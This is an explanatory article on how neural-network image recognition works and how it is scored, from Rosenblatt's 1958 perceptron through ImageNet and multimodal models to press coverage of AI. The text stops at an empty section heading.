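# Hype and Measured Performance in Image Recognition by Neural Networks

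## How machines recognise images and how their accuracy is scored

Image recognition means using computers to identify what a picture shows, such as an object, an animal or a particular person's face. Almost all current systems use neural networks, which are programs built from many simple arithmetic units whose settings come from examples rather than hand-written rules. Since 1958, builders of these networks, companies and newspapers have repeatedly presented them to the public as close to a general solution. Careful measurement has usually supported narrower claims, although some large claims have held up and doubters have also been wrong. Hype usually means public claims that go beyond the evidence available when people make them. Judging whether a claim was hype requires knowing which task the machine performed and how researchers scored it.

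### Classifying, detecting and matching

"Image recognition" covers several tasks, and success at one is weak evidence of success at another. In image classification, the system chooses the label that fits a picture from a fixed list. It can correctly label a street scene "bus" without being scored on whether it recognises the pedestrian in front of the bus. In object detection, the system must find every instance of every listed object and draw a box around each. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how a yearly contest scored both tasks. In detection, a box normally counts only if its overlap with the reference box exceeds half of the two boxes' combined area, and the system loses marks for missed objects, duplicate boxes and boxes around nothing.

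Face matching compares pictures of faces with each other instead of assigning them to a list of categories. NIST (2019), the US standards institute, tests two versions of it separately. Verification checks whether two pictures show the same person, as when a phone unlocks for its owner. Identification compares one picture with a whole collection. In both, the system computes how similar two faces are and reports a match if the similarity is above a threshold. It can wrongly match two different people or fail to match two pictures of the same person. A stricter threshold makes the first error less common and the second more common. A single "accuracy" figure for face recognition therefore means little without the threshold and, for identification, the size of the collection.

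### Weighted sums, layers and the adjustment of weights

In *They used physics to find patterns in information*, Davour (2024) compares ordinary software to a recipe whose steps a programmer writes out. Nobody has managed to write out the steps for telling a dog from a wolf, so a neural network learns the distinction from examples.

A picture enters the network as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel in each colour. Each unit in the network multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a simple function. The most common function when LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) reviewed the field turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones alone. With inputs x₁, x₂, … and weights w₁, w₂, …, the unit computes

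z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, and its output is y = max(0, z).

The network's units are arranged in layers. The first layer takes in the pixels, each later layer takes in the outputs of the one before it, and the last produces one score for each class on the list. The layers in between are called hidden layers. The network's answer is the class with the highest score. For a photograph of a Samoyed, a white, wolf-like dog, LeCun and colleagues show scores of 16 for "Samoyed", 5.7 for "papillon", 2.7 for "Pomeranian", 1.0 for "Arctic fox" and 0.4 for "white wolf".

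Before training, the weights are arbitrary, so the scores are useless. Training compares the scores with the correct ones for the label and changes the weights to shrink the difference. For example, a unit with inputs 1 and 0.5 and weights 0.4 and −0.2 outputs 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. If the correct output is 1, then half the squared difference, a common measure of error, is ½ × 0.7² = 0.245. Calculus shows that this error changes at a rate of −0.7 with the first weight and −0.35 with the second. Both rates are negative, so raising either weight reduces the error. Raising each weight by a tenth of the size of its rate gives 0.47 and −0.165. The output rises to 0.3875 and the error falls to about 0.188.

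A real network may have hundreds of millions of weights, and it repeats this step on small batches of pictures until the average error stops falling. Hidden layers are the hard part to train, because the labels specify only what the last layer should produce. An algorithm called backpropagation solves this by working back through the layers from the output error, using the chain rule of calculus to find how much each weight contributed. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024) credits David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams with showing in 1986 that networks with a hidden layer could learn this way to do tasks that are impossible without one. Others had already applied the same method to related problems.

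Under this procedure, the network can come to depend on any pattern in the pictures that lowers the error, including one that a person would consider irrelevant. Researchers call such a pattern a shortcut if it predicts the right answer in a particular dataset but isn't what the task's designers meant to test.

### What a convolutional network adds

If every unit in the first layer connects to every pixel, each unit needs 120,000 weights for a colour picture of 200 by 200 pixels. A unit that has learned to detect a vertical edge in the top left corner also does not help detect the same edge at the bottom right. Convolutional networks avoid both problems. LeCun and colleagues list four ideas behind them: local connections, shared weights, pooling and many layers.

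Each unit connects to only a small patch of the picture, and a sheet of units, one for each position, shares the same weights. In effect, the network slides a small filter across the picture and records how strongly each patch matches it. A filter that covers 3 by 3 pixels in three colours has 27 weights, however large the picture is. Pooling then summarises neighbouring responses, for instance by keeping only the largest, so that a small shift of the object makes little difference. When a network repeats these steps several times, its early layers typically respond to edges, later ones to arrangements of edges, and still later ones to parts of familiar objects.

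Several American banks used networks of this kind to read handwritten digits on cheques from the mid-1990s, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences. These networks became the standard tool for photographs after one won the ImageNet contest in 2012. Many recent classifiers use a different kind of layer, the transformer, but researchers train and score them in much the same way. All these networks are supervised classifiers, which means that people have trained them on labelled pictures to choose among fixed classes.

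### Test sets, and how ImageNet came about

A network with millions of weights can fit its training pictures closely and still fail on new ones. Researchers therefore evaluate it on a test set of pictures that they keep out of training. Many also keep a third set, the validation set, for comparing versions of a system during development. A benchmark is a fixed test set with a scoring rule, which lets different groups compare their systems.

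ImageNet is the best-known image benchmark. The full collection held 14,197,122 pictures in 21,841 categories by August 2014, but the name usually refers to the 1,000-class subset used in the yearly contest from 2010 to 2017. An earlier contest, PASCAL VOC, had 20 classes, including a single class for dogs, whereas ImageNet had 120 dog breeds from 2012.

A small team could not photograph or label a million objects, so the makers of ImageNet used image search engines. They took categories from WordNet, a dictionary-like database that groups English synonyms and arranges them in a hierarchy, and searched for the synonyms in each category. To get more pictures, they added words from the broader category ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet") and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Each picture's proposed label was the category whose name had retrieved it.

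Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, then checked the proposals. They saw a definition of one category and a set of candidate pictures, and picked out those that contained the object. Several workers voted on each picture. The number of votes needed varied by category, because people agree more readily on what is a cat than on what is a Burmese cat. When Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 of the contest's test pictures by hand, they found five wrong labels.

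That error rate is low, but the workers answered an easier question than the one the networks face. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) point out in *From ImageNet to Image Classification* that the workers only confirmed or rejected one proposed label, without choosing between labels or knowing what the other classes were. A worker shown a terrier labelled as one breed had little reason to reject it, even though ImageNet has 24 terrier breeds. The workers were also told to ignore other objects in the picture, and each picture kept a single label. When Tsipras and colleagues had people re-annotate 10,000 of the pictures, they found that more than a fifth contained objects from at least two ImageNet classes.

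From 2012 the contest used 1,281,167 training pictures (between 732 and 1,300 per class), 50,000 validation pictures and 100,000 test pictures. The organisers withheld the test labels, and entrants sent their systems' answers to a server for marking. Outside the contest, researchers mostly report results on the validation pictures, whose labels are public. The validation and test pictures came from the same kind of search and vote as the training pictures. A high ImageNet score is therefore evidence of how well a system will do on new pictures gathered in the same way. It is weaker evidence under distribution shift, a systematic difference between the pictures a system was trained on and those it meets later.

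### One guess or five

Giving each picture only one label makes scoring difficult. Russakovsky and colleagues give the example of a picture labelled "strawberry" that shows both a strawberry and an apple. A system that answers "apple" has correctly named an object in the picture, but its answer doesn't match the label. The contest therefore let each system give five answers and counted the picture as correct if any of them matched. Top-5 accuracy is the share of pictures counted as correct under this rule. Top-1 accuracy is the share for which the system's first answer matches the label. Reports often give the error instead, which is 100% minus the accuracy.

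As a formula, let dᵢⱼ be 0 if guess j for picture i matches the label and 1 if it does not. The top-5 error over N pictures is then

error = (1/N) Σᵢ minⱼ dᵢⱼ,

where j runs from 1 to 5. The minimum is 0 as soon as one guess matches. For the top-1 error only j = 1 counts. The table works through ten invented pictures.

| Label | Guesses, in order | Top-1 | Top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samoyed | Samoyed, Pomeranian, Arctic fox, white wolf, papillon | right | right |
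| banana | banana, lemon, orange, pineapple, fig | right | right |
| container ship | container ship, dock, liner, crane, fireboat | right | right |
| soccer ball | soccer ball, rugby ball, volleyball, golf ball, croquet ball | right | right |
| screwdriver | screwdriver, hammer, nail, corkscrew, ballpoint | right | right |
| acoustic guitar | acoustic guitar, electric guitar, banjo, violin, cello | right | right |
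| strawberry | apple, strawberry, fig, lemon, orange | wrong | right |
| white wolf | Samoyed, Arctic fox, white wolf, Eskimo dog, Siberian husky | wrong | right |
| church | monastery, palace, dome, church, castle | wrong | right |
| letter opener | ballpoint, screwdriver, ruler, corkscrew, nail | wrong | wrong |

The system's first guess matches the label for six of the ten pictures, so its top-1 accuracy is 60%. Its top-5 accuracy on the same ten pictures is 90%, because the label is among its five guesses for nine of them.

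Top-5 scoring counts an answer as correct if the picture's label is among the model's top five guesses. This is fair when a picture labelled "strawberry" also contains an apple and the model guesses "apple" first, but the same rule excuses a plain mistake when the picture contains only a white wolf. Tsipras and colleagues found in the real data that top-5 scoring corrects for most of the confusion over pictures with several objects, but inflates accuracy on pictures with only one. The contest organisers settled on it from 2012 because top-1 and top-5 error ranked the entrants in the same order. That makes it suitable for picking a winner, but a top-5 accuracy of 95% does not mean that the model's first guess is right 95% of the time.

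Claims that a machine is "better than human" require a human baseline, which is people's score on the same test. For ImageNet, the usual baseline is a top-5 error of 5.1%. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) notes that this figure comes from a random sample of 1,500 test images. Like any human baseline, it depends on who took the test, how much they had practised, and whether they knew the 1,000 classes.

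### Models that answer in text

Since the early 2020s, much of the public discussion has been about multimodal models, which are general-purpose models that take in pictures and text and answer in text. Unlike a supervised classifier, which can only score the classes built into its last layer, a multimodal model has no built-in list of classes, so anyone testing it on ImageNet has to write the classes into the request.

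Ramachandran, Atanov and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?*, tested several multimodal models that companies had released by mid-2025. On ImageNet, OpenAI's GPT-4o did best, with a top-1 accuracy of 77.2%, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash reached 74.8% and Meta's Llama 3.2 reached 49.2%. A specialist classifier reached 90.9%. Newer models have since replaced all of these. The comparison was not quite even, because the testers put several pictures into one request to save money. They saw no significant loss of accuracy in general, but one model, o4-mini, did better with fewer pictures at a time, so a multimodal model's score can depend partly on how the tester asks. The same models could also attempt object detection and depth estimation from written requests alone, without retraining, though specialist systems beat them at every task.

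### Hype cycles and AI winters

Discussions of exaggerated claims about technology often refer to the hype cycle, a curve that the advisory company Gartner introduced in 1995. Gartner (2003) describes it as the typical path of a new technology, from overenthusiasm through disillusionment to an eventual understanding of what the technology is good for. Its five phases are a trigger, a "peak of inflated expectations", a "trough of disillusionment", a "slope of enlightenment" and a "plateau of productivity". In Gartner's *Hype Cycle for Trends Beyond Technology, 2024* (2024), the vertical axis represents expectations, and moving along the curve often takes three to five years, though some innovations "fall off along the way". Whether real expectations follow this shape, including the recovery at the end, has to be tested against evidence.

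An AI winter is a period in which funding for and interest in artificial intelligence fall sharply. The term dates back at least to a 1984 panel discussion in Austin, Texas, at the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), the transcript of that panel, includes a worst case for the next five years described by its chairman, Drew McDermott: big government projects fail, start-up companies close, large firms lose interest, and nobody can get money for anything connected with AI. He remarked that "some" already called this the AI winter. He thought it unlikely, but he worried that expectations had risen too high and wanted researchers to discipline themselves and educate the public.

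The panel disagreed about whether disappointment leads to ruin. Roger Schank of Yale feared that large companies would hire poorly trained groups, get little from them and complain to the government. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon argued that people who found that a system did less than they had hoped would become better informed about the technology, and he saw no clear reason why they should stop paying for research.

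## Case histories from the perceptron to 2011: what was promised and what was recognised

The perceptron brought neural networks into American newspapers. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist, designed it at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, New York. The Office of Naval Research paid for the work and presented it to reporters in Washington in July 1958. Guinness World Records' *First artificial neural network* dates the presentation to 7 July. Nobody had built a perceptron yet. The reporters saw a simulation of one on an IBM 704, a two-million-dollar computer that belonged to the Weather Bureau.

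### The demonstration of July 1958

Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, quotes the New York Times on the simulation. The computer received 100 pictures of a square placed at random on the left or right of the field, and named the correct side 97 times. Rosenblatt told the paper that the computer had learned the difference after thirty or forty squares. According to the same report, later perceptrons would recognise people and call out their names, and recognising printed pages, handwritten letters and spoken commands was within reach. Instant translation of speech would take one more step, which Rosenblatt called difficult.

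Guessing would have scored about 50, so the program had learned something, but the task was very simple. A single unit can solve it with positive weights for the left half of the picture and negative weights for the right half. The program sorted figures by which part of the field they covered and, as Olazaran points out, did not recognise squares. Triangles of the same size in the same places would have produced the same answers.

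Other publications went further than the Times. The New Yorker called the perceptron the first serious rival to the human brain. Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond* recalls Rosenblatt's claim that it would be possible to build brains that reproduced themselves on an assembly line and were conscious of their existence.

Rosenblatt (1961) later blamed the newspapers in *Principles of Neurodynamics*, comparing them to "a pack of happy bloodhounds" and citing a headline from Tulsa, Oklahoma, about a Frankenstein monster. The complaint is only half fair, because much of what the Times printed closely matches an article he wrote himself. In the summer 1958 issue of his laboratory's magazine, *Research Trends*, Rosenblatt (1958) announced the coming birth of a machine that could identify its surroundings "without any human training or control". He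 thought that a perceptron could in principle read print and handwriting and respond to spoken commands. He placed speech translation one stage beyond that, and also discussed automatic pilots and a robot passenger for space flights. But he warned that nobody could yet evaluate such speculation, that practical applications would not come soon, and that the next stage might take two years or ten.

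The evidence in the article is much narrower than the forecasts. Rosenblatt calculated that a perceptron with 100 association units (its middle layer) for each answer, trained on 100 squares and 100 circles, would have a 0.92 chance of correctly identifying a shape it had already seen and a 0.85 chance with a new one. With unlimited training, both probabilities would settle at 0.887. He reported that computer simulations had confirmed the theory's main predictions.

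Marshall Yovits, who was responsible for the perceptron's funding at the Navy, told Olazaran that a government office needs press releases to keep public support. The Navy's announcement was therefore partly an appeal for funding, and it came before there was a machine to test.

### How a perceptron learns

The finished machine, the Mark I, filled a room. It had 400 light sensors in a 20-by-20 grid, 512 association units and eight response units that gave the answer. Fixed wires, mostly placed at random, connected the sensors to the association units, and an association unit switched on when enough of its sensors did. Only the weights between the association units and the response units could change. Each weight was stored on an electrical dial turned by its own small motor. *Mark I Perceptron Operators' Manual* (Hay, Lynch and Smith, 1960) tells operators who want to erase the memory to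 wait about ten minutes for the motors to fall silent. It describes the machine as a tool for studying "a limited class of perceptrons".

A response unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs 1 if the sum reaches a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. Training follows a rule that Rosenblatt published in 1960. If the output o is correct, nothing changes. If it differs from the target t, each weight changes by

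Δwᵢ = η(t − o)vᵢ,

where vᵢ is the input on that connection and η is a fixed step size. Take inputs 1, 1 and 0, weights 0.2, 0.1 and 0.5, a threshold of 0.5 and a step of 0.25. The sum is 0.3, so the output is 0. If the target is 1, the first two weights rise to 0.45 and 0.35, and the third stays put because its input was 0. The sum is now 0.8 and the unit gives the right answer.

Adjusting the weights to correct the answer for one picture can make the answer for another wrong, so it is not obvious that the process ends. Rosenblatt's convergence theorem states that it does if some setting of the weights classifies every training picture correctly. *On Convergence Proofs for Perceptrons* (Novikoff, 1963) gives a short proof, restated here in modern notation. Each picture has a label y, which is +1 or −1, and an input vector v, which includes a constant input so that the threshold can be treated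 as one more weight. Suppose a weight vector w* of length 1 gives y(w*·v) ≥ γ for every picture, where γ is a positive margin, and no v is longer than R. The perceptron starts with all weights at zero and adds yv to them after each mistake.

- Each correction raises w*·w by at least γ, so after k corrections w*·w ≥ kγ.
- A correction happens only when y(w·v) ≤ 0, so it adds at most R² to the squared length of w. After k corrections the length is at most R√k.
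- Since w* has length 1, w*·w cannot exceed the length of w. Hence kγ ≤ R√k, which gives k ≤ (R/γ)².

If R is 2 and γ is 0.1, for example, the machine makes at most 400 mistakes before it stops making any.

Rosenblatt correctly claimed that the perceptron would learn suitable weights whenever such weights existed. Marvin Minsky of MIT, who became his best-known critic, said in an interview that he had not believed this at first, and that he admired Rosenblatt for guessing a theorem so hard to prove. But the theorem guarantees nothing when no suitable weights exist, and it covers only the pictures in the training set. Experiments were needed to find out whether the machine would also recognise new pictures.

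### What the Mark I recognised

The most complete surviving test results come from Albert Murray, an engineer at the same laboratory who wanted to know whether perceptrons could help interpret aerial photographs. *Perceptron Applications in Photo Interpretation* (Murray, 1961) describes how he trained the Mark I to respond to one target shape and then tested it on that shape and others. The shapes could appear anywhere in the field of view, but in these tests they were always upright and at one size.

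| Target | Other pictures in the test | Targets found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| letter X | nine other letters | 10 of 10 | 53 of 90 |
| X-shaped cross | circle, square, triangle, lines, dots | 78 of 78 | 33 of 200 |
| ship against background clutter | clutter alone | 20 of 24 | 3 of 24 |
| aircraft in its shelter | aircraft alone, empty shelter, sheds and trenches | 11 of 12 | 2 of 36 |

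In the first test the machine found every X, but it also responded "X" to every E and every O. A false alarm rate of 59% would have made it unsuitable for Murray's intended job of searching large quantities of mostly uninteresting film. If one picture in a hundred contained the target, an operator would get about 58 false alarms for each real find. The 6% rate in the aircraft test would still produce about six false alarms per find.

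Murray found a partial remedy in showing the machine each figure in four slightly different positions and combining the answers. False alarms for the cross fell from 27% to 3%, and the machine still detected every cross. With a circle, the same method cut the number detected to four out of six. These samples of a few dozen pictures are too small to support firm conclusions.

The ship and the aircraft were silhouettes rather than photographs. Murray's team traced the outlines of objects, filled them in and projected them. The sensors registered only black and white, and Murray explains that an ordinary aerial photograph would have reached the machine as a jumble of black spots. In another test the machine learned a regular grid of dots, like the storage tanks at an oil depot. It recognised the grid every time at the size used in training, and 40% of the time at 60% of that size.

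Rosenblatt's own computer simulations gave a similar result. Ten simulated perceptrons all learned to separate horizontal from vertical bars perfectly within 300 training pictures. Squares and triangles, each of which could appear in any of 400 positions, took far longer to separate, partly because the two shapes overlap so much.

By 1961 Rosenblatt was describing the limits of the simple three-layer machine. He wrote that even if it had learned to tell a circle from a triangle in the upper half of its field, it could not do so in the lower half without practising there. He listed five deficiencies: the machines might have to be too large, learn too slowly, depend too much on a trainer, generalise poorly, and fail to pick out the parts of a complex scene. The dependence on a trainer contradicted the 1958 promise of learning without human control. When the machines reinforced their own answers,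 they reached useful results only under exceptional conditions. Rosenblatt expected more elaborate designs to fix most of the five deficiencies, but he was unsure about the last.

### A customer that tried it and gave up

The CIA had a practical use for a machine that could recognise objects, because its photo-interpretation centre was receiving more spy-plane and satellite film than its staff could examine, even with heavy overtime. *Undercover Algorithm* (O'Connor, 2022) uses declassified documents to trace the centre's attempt between 1963 and 1966 to develop the perceptron into a tool for its interpreters.

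In June 1963 the centre's managers called such systems promising but said all of them were limited because something else first had to bring each object to a standard size and orientation. The CIA's *Report on Perceptron and Conflex Concerning Automated Image Recognition*, on a briefing that March, describes how other systems found, isolated and standardised the object, and the perceptron handled only the last step. In 1958 Rosenblatt had dismissed this kind of standardisation as extremely cumbersome and had offered the perceptron as a way to do without it.

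In January 1966 the centre signed a new research contract that left the perceptron out. According to the justification, all the systems developed so far, including several rivals, had serious deficiencies. The Mark I went to the Smithsonian in 1967.

### Exclusive-or, parity and connectedness

The best-known objection to perceptrons is mathematical and concerns exclusive-or. In a picture with two pixels, x₁ and x₂, each lit (1) or dark (0), a single unit computing exclusive-or should output 1 when exactly one pixel is lit. Each of the four possible pictures puts a condition on the unit's weights.

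| x₁ | x₂ | Correct output | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 < θ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | w₁ ≥ θ |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | w₂ ≥ θ |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ < θ |

Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2θ. Since θ is positive, w₁ + w₂ must be greater than θ, which contradicts the fourth condition. No weights meet all four conditions, so training cannot find any. On a graph, the four pictures are the corners of a square with matching answers at opposite corners, and no straight line separates the two pairs.

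This limit applies to a single unit connected directly to the pixels, but a perceptron also has association units. If just one of these, with output h, switches on only when both pixels are lit, a response unit that fires when x₁ + x₂ − 2h ≥ 1 computes exclusive-or. The important quantity is how many pixels an association unit has to take as input at once, which is the subject of *Perceptrons* (1969), by Minsky and his MIT colleague Seymour Papert. They defined the order of a perceptron as the largest number of pixels that any of its association units takes as input.

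Their result on parity extends exclusive-or to n pixels. To decide whether the number of lit pixels is odd, a perceptron needs at least one association unit connected to all n. The proof turns the perceptron's weighted sum into a polynomial. If no unit is connected to more than k pixels, the sum can be written with products of at most k pixel values. Parity depends only on how many pixels are lit, so averaging the sum over every rearrangement of the pixels does not change the answers. The average is a polynomial of degree at most k in the number of lit pixels. To classify every picture correctly, it must cross the threshold between 0 and 1 lit pixels, between 1 and 2, and so on up to n, which makes n crossings. A polynomial of degree k can cross at most k times, so k must be at least n. An association unit in the Mark I had at most 40 connections to the machine's 400 sensors, so the machine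 could not compute parity over the whole field.

The second famous result concerns connectedness, meaning whether a figure is all in one piece. Minsky and Papert proved that the order a perceptron needs to detect this grows without limit as the picture gets larger. People can't always judge connectedness at a glance either. The book's cover shows two spiral mazes, and a reader has to trace the lines to find out which is connected.

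These theorems are correct and apply to machines with one layer of adjustable weights. Minsky and Papert proved nothing comparable about networks in which several layers learn. They offered an "intuitive judgement" that the extension would be "sterile", and called confirming or rejecting that judgement an important research problem. Readers who took the book as a proof against neural networks in general read more into it than it proved.

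Rosenblatt had already tried to train the earlier layer with a "back-propagating" procedure, which passed errors from the response unit back to the association units and changed their connections at random with set probabilities. In simulations with only 20 association units, networks with many adjustable connections eventually outperformed those with fixed wiring. But if the connections changed too readily, the network became unstable because it altered its early layer while still adjusting the later one. Rosenblatt had no proof that the procedure would always find a solution.

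### Did the book end the research?

Olazaran, who interviewed people on both sides, presents the dispute over Minsky and Papert's 1969 proofs as a controversy that symbolic AI won. Symbolic AI, which builds programs that manipulate symbols according to explicit rules, competed with neural networks for money. In the usual short version of the story, Minsky and Papert published their proofs and research on neural networks stopped. Olazaran later called this story of a decisive refutation the "official history". In his account, the mathematics could be read in more than one way, and the reading that condemned the whole approach prevailed because it justified the position symbolic AI had gained.

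His best evidence comes from Minsky and Papert, who won the dispute. Papert wrote in 1988 that there had been "some hostility" behind the research, and that it was motivated partly by the money and effort going into misleading attempts to apply such networks. Minsky said that by 1965 the researchers were asking for money to build bigger machines "but they didn't seem to be going anywhere". In the book, Minsky and Papert described their motive as a "therapeutic compulsion". Charles Rosen, who led a neural network project at the Stanford Research Institute, thought that Minsky resented an upstart's fame in a field Minsky had abandoned.

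Perceptron projects were losing funding at least three years before Minsky and Papert's book appeared. By March 1963, a CIA memo had alluded to the Navy's withdrawal of perceptron funding. The CIA's own support ended in January 1966, as did the Army contract for Rosen's project, whose team moved on to a robot controlled by symbolic AI. O'Connor nevertheless repeats that the book made research and funding go dormant, although the documents he found show that one sponsor had left earlier for practical reasons. Minsky and Papert's criticism could still have influenced sponsors long before it was in print, since they began the work around 1963 and Minsky had been attacking perceptrons at conferences before that.

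The Mark I mistook every E for an X, and the four conditions for exclusive-or contradict each other. Neither fact depended on who won the controversy, so Olazaran goes too far here in holding, as a general principle, that technical superiority is the result of winning a scientific controversy and cannot explain the victory. His account is much stronger on how those facts led to the verdict that networks with several trained layers were not worth pursuing, which no experiment or proof of the 1960s supported.

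The winners were no more careful in public. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years, though Minsky denied having said it. Rosen, whose robot featured in the same article, told Olazaran that the article contained a lot of rubbish and had brought his group "a lot of notoriety", but he seems not to have minded the attention.

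### The second wave and the reading of cheques

After the 1960s the word "neuron" became a liability. Bernard Widrow of Stanford and his student Marcian Hoff had devised another learning rule in 1960. Widrow had named his device the adaline, for "adaptive linear neuron", but later changed this to "adaptive linear element".

The Widrow–Hoff rule proved more important than Rosenblatt's. It changes each weight in proportion to the difference between the target and the weighted sum, before the threshold turns that sum into 0 or 1. Backpropagation, which Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams made famous in 1986, extends this idea to hidden layers. The extension does not work with a hard threshold, because a small change in a weight usually leaves the output unchanged, so the derivative does not show which way to change the weight. Rumelhart and his colleagues used units whose output rises smoothly, so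 that every weight has a measurable effect on the error. A small network trained this way learns exclusive-or from examples. That result refuted the judgement that extending perceptrons to more layers was sterile, but it did not contradict the theorems of 1969.

Olazaran calls what followed a "neural network explosion". New companies, among them the Hecht-Nielsen Neurocomputer Corporation in San Diego, sold hardware and software for neural networks, and large conferences began in 1987. The showpiece of that year was NETtalk, which learned to pronounce written English and was played on American breakfast television. Audiences were impressed to hear its babbling turn into words, although the network did not understand the text it pronounced.

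Image recognition had a less dramatic but more lasting success in 1989, when Yann LeCun's group at AT&T's Bell Laboratories trained a convolutional network on handwritten postal code digits from mail that passed through the Buffalo post office. The group used 7,291 digits for training and 2,007 for testing, and the network misclassified 5% of the test digits. After rejecting the 12% with the least certain classifications, it misclassified 1% of the rest.

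That option to decline made the technology useful to banks. According to the group's 1998 report on its cheque reader, banks considered such a system worth buying once it could read half the cheques with an error rate below 1%, because people could handle the rest. In a test on business cheques, the system read 82% correctly, misread 1% and passed 17% to a person. Versions of the system were reading several million cheques a day.

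In 1958 the New York Times reported that reading handwritten letters was within a perceptron's reach. Three decades later, a better network could read the ten digits, after other software had found each one, separated it from its neighbours and scaled it to a standard size. The CIA's interpreters had needed the same preparation for their images but lacked it. A bank can rely on digits being written roughly upright in a known part of a form, whereas spy film had no such regular layout.

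### Out of favour again

During the 1990s many researchers left neural networks for other methods, especially the support vector machine, which Vladimir Vapnik and colleagues developed at Bell Laboratories. Like the perceptron, it separates two classes with a weighted sum, usually after transforming the inputs, but it chooses the weights that maximise the margin γ from the convergence proof. This calculation has a single best solution that a user can be sure of finding, whereas backpropagation gradually reduces the error from its starting weights and might stop at a poor solution.

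Accuracy doesn't explain the change, at least for digits. In the 1998 comparison by LeCun's group, the best support vector machine and the best single convolutional network each misread about 0.8% of 10,000 test digits, and the network needed far less arithmetic per digit. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton recalled in their 2015 review that most researchers had thought it infeasible to learn useful features through many layers and had expected training to get stuck in poor solutions. They wrote that this is rarely a problem in practice with large networks. The fear was reasonable in theory, but few people had tested it on large networks, because they lacked the computers and the labelled pictures.

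Some doubters were confident enough to bet against neural networks. In March 1995 Vapnik bet Larry Jackel, his department head at Bell Laboratories, a fancy dinner that within ten years no one in his right mind would use neural networks essentially like those of 1995. Jackel bet another dinner that by 2000 people would understand quantitatively why large networks worked as well as they did. Both lost, because in 2005 people were still using such networks and nobody could fully explain their performance.

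The doubters had a point about photographs. By 2011 nobody had shown that a network trained by backpropagation could beat other methods at sorting ordinary photographs into a thousand classes, and anyone who promised it in 1995 would have been guessing. The evidence came from the 2012 ImageNet contest.

### What hindsight does to these stories

Many of Rosenblatt's forecasts have come true. Machines now recognise faces, read handwriting and translate speech. But whether his claims were hype depends on the evidence available in 1958, which was a simulation that could tell left from right and some calculations about squares and circles. The systems that eventually did these things also differ from his in the most important respect, since they train all their layers.

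Judging by hindsight can be just as unfair to the people who stopped funding the perceptron. According to O'Connor, it lacked fast enough processors, enough pictures to learn from, and enough storage. He estimates that the first two did not arrive until the twenty-first century. An agency with film to examine in 1966 could hardly have waited that long, so its decision to stop funding was sound even though the general idea later succeeded.

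Later recollections are also weak evidence. In their 1969 book, Minsky and Papert put the number of groups experimenting with perceptrons at perhaps a hundred. Twenty years later, Minsky told Olazaran that there had been "maybe thousands of projects". The larger number makes the failure look more thorough, but nothing suggests that it came from a new count. The 97 correct answers reported in July 1958 are weak evidence too, because the source is a newspaper account of a demonstration staged for the press.

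*Neurons spike back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) tracks academic influence by counting citations rather than relying on anyone's recollections. It takes 106,278 publications that mention terms such as "perceptron" or "deep learning" and 65,522 that mention terms from symbolic AI such as "expert system", and compares how many publications from each period the two groups cite. It also describes neural networks as a tradition that the symbolic camp long mocked and ostracised. The results depend on the choice of search terms, which do not include "Adaline", for instance. Citations also measure what researchers paid attention to, which in the 1990s was a poor guide to how well networks read digits.

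The choice of cases also introduces bias. Much has been written about the perceptron because its descendants succeeded. The CIA's visitors in March 1963 also heard about Conflex, a "conditioned reflex" computer for recognising images, which histories of the field rarely mention. Case histories can establish who promised what, on which evidence, and in what order things happened, but measuring the share of promises that fail requires a sample of claims chosen without regard to how they turned out.

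## What studies of press and company statements show

Researchers who study press coverage can avoid some of the bias in case histories by choosing the newspapers and the period before they know what the articles contain. In a content analysis, they answer the same questions about every article in the sample, such as whether it is optimistic or whom it quotes, and count the answers. Usually two or more people code the same articles separately, which shows how much the answers depend on the reader. Most of these studies cover artificial intelligence as a whole, so they describe the general press coverage surrounding claims about image recognition better than the claims themselves.

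### Thirty years of the New York Times

For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) started with more than three million articles that the New York Times published between January 1986 and the middle of 2016. They kept the paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", just over 8,000 in all, and paid three Mechanical Turk workers to rate each one on how closely it related to AI and how optimistic it was about AI's future. The workers also marked which hopes and concerns from a list each paragraph expressed.

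Over the whole period, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by roughly two or three to one. AI's share of Times articles fell after 1987, reached its lowest point in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009. The share of AI articles that expressed fear of losing control of AI more than tripled after the 1980s. Complaints about lack of progress were most common in 1988, when the Times described an industry in retreat because it had not delivered machines "that can recognize objects or reason like a human".

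The workers almost always agreed on whether a paragraph was about AI, but only 70% agreed on whether it was optimistic or pessimistic, so the ratio is approximate. Fast and Horvitz counted a paragraph as expressing a hope or concern if at least one worker ticked that item. When they checked this rule on one concern, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the ticked paragraphs did not express it.

Coverage can also be optimistic without exaggerating, as an accurate report that a network had halved an error rate would be. A story about robots about to seize power would count as pessimistic, even though it might greatly overstate what machines can do.

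### Who supplies the claims

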